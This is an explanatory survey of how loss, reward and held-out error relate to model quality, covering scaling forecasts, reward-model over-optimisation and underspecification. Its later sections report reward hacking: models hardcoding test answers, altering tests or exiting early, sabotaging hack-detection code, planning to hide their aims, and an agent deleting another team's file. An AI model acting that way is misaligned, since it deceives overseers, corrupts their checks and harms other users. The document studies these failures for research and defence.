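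Small differences in loss are weak evidence of which model is better. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 150-million-weight model to seven others trained on altered versions of the same text, for example with some tokens replaced at random. All seven had a lower loss than the standard model and a higher average accuracy on five tests. But the most accurate, at 43.3%, had only the fourth-lowest loss, and the one with the lowest loss averaged 42.9%. Scores on individual tests are noisy for models this small, so the accuracy ranking could easily change in another set of runs.

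### Tasks that do not follow the loss

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' experiments, including those left out of the average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

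The two studies are compatible, since one forecast an average over selected tasks and the other examined every task separately. The 39% figure also depends on which models were studied. Many were too small to do better than chance on the harder tasks, and a task with no trend among these models might have a clear one among larger models. But developers who use small runs to predict a large one face the same difficulty, because they have results only from the small runs.

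Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of validation text can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection, and plotted the models' scores on two tests against loss.

| Test | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on computer code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings for everyday passages) | The two sets of models follow the same curve | C4 models score much higher at the same loss |
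| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama models score higher at the same loss | C4 models score higher at the same loss |

Both columns use the same models and test scores, and differ only in the text used to calculate the loss. A likely explanation is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has a high loss on code even if it handles ordinary English well. At any given loss on code, the C4 model is therefore further along in its training than the RedPajama model and does better on tests in English.

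Changes to a test can matter as much as changes to the data. Lourie and colleagues compared the results with those of another project that had trained models on some of the same text and used 10 of the same tests. Scores on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in the other. One difference was the number of answers the models could choose from. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, the second project's models showed no trend, but they covered only a narrow range of losses. The first project's models covered a wider range and did show a trend.

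In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), Ge, Xing and colleagues reported a related problem with forecasting scores directly from computation. They trained two series of models with the same design but different proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. The two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, after the same amount of computation. A forecast based on one mixture of data may therefore fail if the developer changes the mixture for the final run.

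### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers call an ability emergent when test scores stay near zero across many small models and then rise sharply in a larger one. Some of these jumps come from the way the test is scored. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a model can improve steadily on each token while its score for complete answers appears to jump.

Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, given that the earlier ones are right, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰. The loss on each token is −ln p.

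| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 nats | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 nats | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 nats | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 nats | 82% |

On a test with 200 questions, a model with p = 0.70 would probably get none right and one with p = 0.80 would get about two. Raising p by another 0.10, to 0.90, would increase the number of correct answers tenfold. From the scores of the first two models alone, a developer might conclude that neither had learned anything useful for the task. The probability of the correct tokens would have shown the progress much earlier, so some researchers forecast that probability and then convert it to a score.

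This calculation doesn't explain every jump. Many multiple-choice tests require only one token, such as the letter of the chosen option, so small errors can't multiply over a long answer. Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value, even on measures that give credit for small improvements. Lourie and colleagues cite other work in which jumps remained "stubbornly emergent" after researchers changed the measure. In such cases, researchers can't use small models that haven't reached the threshold to predict at what loss the score will start to rise, or how quickly.

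The calculation also cannot explain why scores on some tasks fall as models improve. Exact scoring can make a gradual improvement look sudden, but it cannot turn it into a decline, because p²⁰ always rises when p rises. Scores declined on some of the 28 irregular tasks, so on at least those, the models must have become worse at producing the answers the test required.

### Lower loss and a worse model after fine-tuning

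Gadre and colleagues tested their models right after pretraining, but developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. Several studies have found that the pretrained model with the lower loss is not always the better one after fine-tuning.

In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. After the same fine-tuning on instructions, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though the extra pretraining had improved the model before fine-tuning. The researchers called this effect catastrophic overtraining and attributed it to the weights becoming more sensitive to change, so that the same fine-tuning did more damage to what the model had already learned. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on well over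 2,000 tokens per weight, about a hundred times as many as Chinchilla.

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports a similar decline in models trained on recordings of brain activity, whose scores on 23 classification tasks could fall while pretraining loss was still improving. For one model with 46 million weights, fine-tuning the best checkpoint, from epoch 29, gave an average accuracy of 59.1%, while fine-tuning the last one tested gave 57.1%. The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its test scores, so luck may account for part of the gap.

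Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and safety. In one group, each model had about a billion weights and 140 training tokens per weight. The loss after pretraining was 2.609 nats with the usual weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models with higher losses did noticeably better than the one with the usual setting, and the model with a weight decay of 0.3 did best.

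In four of the five groups of models that Han and colleagues trained, the best weight decay for fine-tuned performance was higher than the best one for pretraining loss. In the fifth, the two were equal. Lower loss still tended to go with better performance within each group, so a developer who ignored loss would often choose a worse model. But an extremely high weight decay of 10 could substantially damage pretraining.

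Han and colleagues suggest several reasons why stronger weight decay helped. They trained simple classifiers to identify a text's sentiment or topic from a model's internal values, and these were usually more accurate for models with stronger weight decay. Fine-tuning may have benefited from this better-organised information. Models with stronger weight decay also had a smaller gap between training loss and validation loss, where the researchers measured it. They did not test whether either change caused the improvement. They also caution that very large or heavily over-trained models might gain more from a lower loss than from being easier to fine-tune.

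### Using the losses on individual tokens

Since averaging hides so much, some researchers have tried to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens. Ge and colleagues replaced the ordinary mean with a weighted one. They trained a small addition to an existing language model to give each token in a set of 550 test examples a weight, chosen so that the weighted loss would predict a particular benchmark score as well as possible:

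weighted loss = (1/n) × ( w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … )

Here n is the number of characters in the text, which makes models with different tokenisers easier to compare. An S-shaped curve then converts the result into a predicted accuracy. Ge and colleagues fitted the weights and the curve mainly to smaller models from several open model families, and tested the forecasts on larger models such as Llama-3-70B and Qwen2-72B. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of their reported mean squared error.

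| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Ordinary mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 3.8 | 15.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.9 | 27.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| C-Eval (subjects in Chinese) | 6.1 | 16.3 |
| CMMLU (subjects in Chinese) | 5.8 | 16.4 |

The weights helped on every benchmark except HellaSwag. In one reasoning puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the tokens with the highest weights were ones the model could predict only by following the swaps. But the method needs known scores from many models to learn its weights, and the text came from the same benchmarks the method was used to predict. It has not been shown to work for an ability that no existing test measures.

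*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual S-shaped formula with a small neural network. The network takes the probabilities a model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text, along with the model's test scores so far, and predicts its later scores. The researchers trained it on the records of 144 pretraining runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of new runs, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The formula's average error was 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss. The network's forecasts correctly identified the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the formula's.

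Most of the improvement came from the earlier test scores. A version of the network that received no information about loss achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and the token probabilities supplied the rest. Adding the average probability instead of the individual ones made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten main benchmarks. A developer who has already begun a run may therefore learn more from testing its early checkpoints than from analyzing the loss in more detail. The network can't replace the kind of forecast OpenAI made for GPT-4, because there are no test scores before a run begins. It was also trained and tested only on tasks scored by accuracy, such as multiple-choice questions, and Hu and colleagues note that tasks requiring a model to write its own answers may behave differently.

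## Reward as the training score in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model on text it writes itself, whereas pretraining and supervised fine-tuning score it on existing text. The training program gives the model a prompt, such as a question or a programming task, and samples one or more responses. It computes a reward for each response, a number that should be higher for a better response, and then adjusts the weights to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

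The data therefore shift as the model learns. A developer can keep some prompts out of training, but no fixed set of responses represents what the model will write a thousand steps later. If the model first writes one-paragraph answers and then learns to write long ones with headings, a held-out set of its early answers contains almost nothing like its current ones. Even if the developer checked that the reward agreed with human judgement on the early answers, it may not agree on the new ones.

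### Why the policy loss says little about quality

Training programs print a loss during reinforcement learning too, but a low value doesn't mean that the responses are good. In many current methods, the program samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward. The result is the response's advantage, A. In its simplest form, the loss over n responses is:

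policy loss = −( ratio₁ × A₁ + … + ratioₙ × Aₙ ) / n

Each ratio is the probability of a response under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. When the program first computes the loss on fresh responses, the two sets of weights are the same, so every ratio is 1. The advantages always add up to zero, so this first loss is zero.

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If one attempt is correct, its advantage is 0.875 and the other seven each have an advantage of −0.125. If seven attempts are correct later in training, each has an advantage of 0.125 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.875. The loss is zero both times, although the model has gone from mostly wrong to mostly right. The gradient of the loss is not zero, because the ratios change as the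 weights change, so the step still makes correct answers more likely.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation from an online course, gives a more general reason to ignore the loss value. The loss formula is useful because a small step against its gradient raises the expected reward, but this holds only at the current weights and on data those weights produced. After one step, the loss on that batch is no longer connected to performance.

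Developers watch other figures instead, starting with the average reward. They also track how far the model has moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

K = E( log π(y) − log π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability the current model gives to a response y, π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gives it, and E is an average over the current model's responses. If a typical response is now 400 times as likely as it was at the start, the divergence is about 6 nats. The larger the divergence, the less the developer can rely on checks of the starting model's responses.

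Response length is another useful warning sign, because a reward that tends to favour longer answers can lead a model to pad its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions earlier OpenAI experiments in which optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

Developers score the model on held-out prompts with the same reward to see whether the improvement extends beyond the training prompts. But a flaw in the reward inflates both the training and held-out scores, so developers also need a measure that is not used in training, such as human ratings.

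### Reward models and held-out comparisons

No simple program can determine whether an answer is helpful or a summary is clear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they prefer. It gives each response a single number, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

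P( A preferred to B ) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(r_A − r_B) )

Developers train the reward model with cross-entropy, so its loss on one comparison is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_better − r_worse)

If the preferred response has a reward of 1.5 and the other has 0.5, the predicted probability of that preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the person had preferred the other response, the loss would be 1.31. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the probability or the loss, so an average reward of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a 3 from another.

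Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines as the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. Even an ideal reward model can score well below 100%, because human judgements are inconsistent. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) simulated inconsistent labels by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores of a large reward model. Of these labels, 33.6% contradicted the large model's ranking, so a reward model that reproduced that ranking perfectly would have had an accuracy of only 66.4%.

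A reward model's accuracy is also a weak guide to how good a language model trained with it will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between the two in a simulated setting, where reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that language models did best with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. It tested relevance, factuality and completeness separately and used other models as judges, so the finding may not apply to reward models that score general helpfulness.

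Accuracy seems most useful for ruling out bad reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with the results of using them to train language models by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. The reward model's compatibility with the training setup mattered more than its score. Results got much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the top-scoring reward models gave no improvement.

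One reason for the weak relationship is that accuracy depends only on which response in a pair gets the higher reward, while the size of the difference also affects training. A reward model that scores a good answer 2.0 and a bad one 1.9 is as accurate as one that scores them 2.0 and −3.0, but the second model pushes the policy away from the bad answer much harder unless the program rescales the rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also warns that accuracy alone may not indicate how good a reward model is for training.

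The other reason is that held-out pairs contain ordinary responses, whereas training searches for the responses with the highest reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the reward model to score it above every response without the flaw. About 0.2% of pairs include such a response, so the error lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But a developer who generates 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward will pick a flawed one about 63% of the time.

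### How far a proxy can be pushed

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

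They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n doesn't change the weights, but it does change the distribution of the final responses, and the divergence has a simple formula:

K = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. Writing d for the square root of K, the gold score under best-of-n followed this curve:

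gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The starting model's average score counts as zero, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it for n up to 60,000, so its fit for n above 1,000 was a prediction.

With a = 1 and b = 0.1, for example, the gold score is d − 0.1d². Its slope is 1 − 0.2d, which reaches zero at d = 5. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d in the experiments, and for simplicity the table uses d itself as the proxy score.

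| d | Divergence (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

At d = 10, the responses are no better than the starting model's, yet the proxy score is twice what it was at the peak. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have no reason to stop. These constants make the arithmetic easy but put the peak, at d = 5, far beyond anything Gao and colleagues tested. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion responses to each prompt, while their largest n corresponds to d = 3.2. In their experiments, gold scores started to fall before the end of the measured range.

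For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d × (a − b log d), which bends more gradually. PPO also needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the scores. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions, the share of any gain in the proxy score that is real is:

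share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half the gain is real. This share is never negative, so this kind of noise can slow the rise in true reward but can't make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the shift in the data. For example, longer answers may always be better among the responses a reward model trained on. The model then keeps rewarding extra length in answers far longer than any it trained on, where more length no longer helps.

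Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score held up better under heavy optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss were equally robust, whether a larger network or more data had produced that loss.

Many developers subtract a divergence penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was much like that of early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on the training settings.

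The gold model was a stand-in for people, who can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback in 2017, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human labels were wrong, so even a reward model that reproduced them faithfully would have given the hand a high score.

### Later evidence on over-optimisation

Some newer methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether these methods avoid over-optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation,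 and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues explained why the true reward at first rises in proportion to d. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a policy with divergence K and any positive number t, they show that the average gain in true reward satisfies:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives:

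gain ≤ σ√(2K)

So a divergence of 2 nats can raise the average true reward by at most two standard deviations, and doubling that limit takes 8 nats. This holds for every optimisation method, even with a perfect reward model.

A limited number of comparisons sets a second limit. With M comparisons, of which each prompt can use only those about relevant responses, the full result is:

gain ≤ σ√( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

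Here p is the probability that a response is relevant to a prompt. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons can support about 8.7 nats of useful divergence. Moving the policy further cannot raise this limit and risks the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Developers can allow more divergence as they collect more comparisons, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

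To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is correct. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better when the labels had no noise. Curves that rose with M or √M fitted much worse. More data brought sharply diminishing returns, but the study did not use human labels or train a policy with reinforcement learning.

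### Rewards checked by program

For mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid a learned reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome. The program might compare a final answer with the known one, or run unit tests, which are small programs that call the model's code with chosen inputs and check the results.

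Such a program applies the same rule every time, but it checks only a proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose a task is to write a function that sorts a list, and three unit tests check it on three lists. A function that checks for those lists and returns stored answers gets full reward without sorting anything. A model can also pass by changing the test files or making the test program exit early with a success code. These are examples of reward hacking, and a model can learn them without a general plan to cheat.

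Under the advantage formula, a rare hack can spread quickly. If a task is too hard for the model and one of eight attempts happens to pass by exiting early, that attempt has an advantage of 0.875, and the seven honest attempts that failed each have −0.125. The update makes exiting early more likely and honest attempts less likely. As the hack spreads, the average reward rises just as it would if the model were learning to program.

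When a model exploits a flaw in its reward, more training against the same reward does not push it to stop. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid-based environments, built in 2017 to study the safety of reinforcement learning, for use with language models. The models exploited the proxy rewards, and reinforcement learning did not correct the failures. The environments are much simpler than real programming work, but the explanation applies beyond them, because training cannot improve on a hack that already earns the maximum reward.

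Developers can check for reward hacking by comparing the training reward with a score from hidden tests that the model cannot tamper with. Changes in the weights may also be a warning sign. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that in mathematics training, the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting the updates to directions from a clean run delayed the hacking and better preserved performance, but the method requires such a run and did not eliminate hacking.

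### Anthropic's study of reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on unit tests can do more serious harm to a model than making it a worse programmer. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through further training on documents that described them or through instructions in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own production training, chosen because they were vulnerable to those hacks.

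The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores worsened on tests of other misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded. In one test, the model worked as a programming agent on code for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the code. In another, the researchers asked it about its goals, and in half of its responses its reasoning included plans to appear well-behaved while hiding different aims. Narrow fine-tuning can cause a similar spread of misbehaviour.

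After ordinary safety training, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in tests where it worked as an agent. A developer who had run only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the training had solved the problem.

Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the hacking. The second was to use more varied prompts in safety training, including ones that resembled the agent tasks. The third was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. A one-line change to the instructions reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic attributes this to the model no longer learning to associate hacking with being a bad actor. Inoculation does not make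 the model better at the tasks, so developers still have to fix the environments.

The study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model information about the hacks and chose vulnerable environments. It does show that a flawed reward can change behaviour well outside the tasks it scores. The reward curve can't reveal this misbehaviour, but developers can track it with separate tests during the run.

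In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that apply the first remedy. According to The Indian Express, they recommend having both AI agents and human reviewers check training tasks, and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test. OpenAI also advises against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

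### Measured rates of reward hacking

Estimates of how often finished models hack depend heavily on the test. One kind of test gives a model tasks with no honest solution, so any apparent success must involve cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

| Impossible task | Instructions | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
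|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | No warning against hacking | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Programming | Warning against hacking | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | No warning against hacking | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Warning against hacking | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model hacked less in every condition. The warning also substantially reduced its hacking, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the graphical tasks when told not to. Hacking rates should be lower on ordinary work, because most ordinary tasks have an honest solution.

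Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a tracker rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

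Another benchmark, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests for shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on it, at 11%. The same model's rate on Gray Swan's test was 4.1%.

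## Models with equal held-out error that behave differently

Two models can have the same held-out error and still behave very differently on data unlike their training data, even if the held-out set is very large and the developer has never misused it. This is because held-out error estimates expected loss, which is defined as an average over the distribution the training data came from.

### Inputs that the loss does not cover

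The expected loss weights the loss on each possible input x by P(x), the probability of that input in the training distribution:

R(f) = Σ P(x) × loss(f(x), y)

Suppose two models, f and g, differ only on a set of inputs A, and the loss on any one input lies between 0 and B. When we subtract R(g) from R(f), the inputs outside A cancel, and each input in A contributes at most B × P(x). Therefore:

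|R(f) − R(g)| ≤ B × P(A)

For cross-entropy, B is 13.8 nats if both models always give the correct answer a probability of at least one in a million. If one input in a million belongs to A, the losses differ by at most 0.000014 nats, and a held-out set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing any input from A. If P(A) is zero, the expected losses are equal, and no held-out set from the training distribution can distinguish the models. Collecting more data from that distribution would reduce sampling error but still yield no examples from A, so breaking down the results by category wouldn't help either.

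Once the models are in use, their inputs come from another distribution Q, and the two models' losses can differ by as much as B × Q(A). Q(A) can be large even when P(A) is zero. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanner, every image after that may belong to A.

Training has the same limitation, because inputs absent from the training data add nothing to the gradient. The model's output for them depends on what it learned from other inputs, its design and its random starting weights. Someone can also deliberately make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular cue, and held-out error does not reveal this if the held-out data lack the cue.

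The data may do little to determine which rule a model learns. Suppose a classifier has to sort pictures of circles and squares, and in the training data every circle is red and every square is blue.

| Picture | Share of training data | Output of a model that uses shape | Output of a model that uses colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 50% | Circle | Circle |
| Blue square | 50% | Square | Square |
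| Blue circle | 0% | Circle | Square |
| Red square | 0% | Square | Circle |

Both models make no errors on the training set or on any held-out set from the same source. If a fifth of the pictures in deployment have a missing combination, the model that uses colour gets 20% wrong and the other gets none wrong. Two more rules fit the data perfectly, one that labels both missing combinations "circle" and one that labels both "square". With k missing combinations and two possible labels, there are 2ᵏ such rules, which is over a million when k is 20.

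The developer knows that shape is what matters here, but the data don't contain that information. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, point out that the right choice depends on the task. Shape is the better guide for recognising birds against unusual backgrounds, while colour or texture can be a sensible one for traffic signs and medical images. They conclude that a developer cannot use accuracy on familiar data to choose a model for unfamiliar data without a further assumption.

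### Two ways to learn the wrong rule

A shortcut is a feature, such as colour in the example above, that predicts the label in the training data but not in some setting where people will use the model. Models come to rely on shortcuts in two situations, and the remedies differ.

A shortcut can lower a model's held-out error. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink could reflect things the doctor knew that weren't visible in the photograph. Suppose the lesion's appearance alone allows a correct diagnosis 85% of the time, and appearance and ink together allow 92%. A model that ignores the ink then has almost twice the held-out error of one that uses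 it. Training and validation both favour the model that uses the ink, which is the wrong choice if the model is supposed to make the first assessment, before a doctor has marked the skin. More data of the same kind would favour the same model, so the developer has to change the data, for instance by collecting photographs without ink.

In the other situation, the shortcut gives no advantage, but the score gives no reason to avoid it either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person at first infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate:

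growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D, which is the epidemic's initial growth rate. This rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the epidemic peaks with about 23% of the population infected at once in the first and about 40% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. A good solution exists, but the developer needs extra information to identify it, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious.

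Retraining with a different random seed can help tell the two situations apart. The seed determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the shortcut improves the score, every run should learn it, but if several solutions fit the data equally well, different runs may learn different ones.

The test works only in one direction, though, because every run can fail in the same way even when a good solution was available. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why this happens even on easy tasks. Suppose most of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass. A classifier can need larger weights to separate all the photographs by the animal alone than to separate just the few exceptions by the animal, so a classifier that favours small weights uses the grass for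 most photographs and the animal for the rest. Gradient descent also learns to rely on the grass early, because grass is correlated with the label, and can take a very long time to stop relying on it.

### The same training with different random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification in several systems of practical size. They trained each one repeatedly, changing only details such as the random seed, and confirmed that the models had nearly the same held-out performance. They then ran stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to differ from the training data in ways that matter for its use.

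For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much larger set of images. The stress tests used distorted versions of the ImageNet validation images, along with ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

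| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

All the copies share the fall in average accuracy, so underspecification shows up in the standard deviations instead. The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 images in the test, the chance selection of images would explain only about 0.2 points of that variation. The copies that did best on ordinary images were not reliably better on distorted ones, so a developer who kept the copy with the highest validation accuracy would have been choosing more or less at random with respect to accuracy on distorted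 images.

Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual images. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

The retinal-imaging case is closer to a real deployment. The model looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, partly to help clinics that have few doctors and may use different cameras from those in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies from different random starting weights, using photographs from four types of camera, and tested them on a fifth. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. The copies' AUC varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test set. This difference was statistically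 significant even after accounting for the extra noise in smaller samples (z = 2.47, p = 0.007).

Two of the ten copies also differed in calibration, which is how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. Their calibration was nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. A clinic that refers every patient above a fixed probability could refer quite different numbers of people depending on which copy it used. This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result because it comes from only ten copies and a few hundred images, but the resulting error would be more serious.

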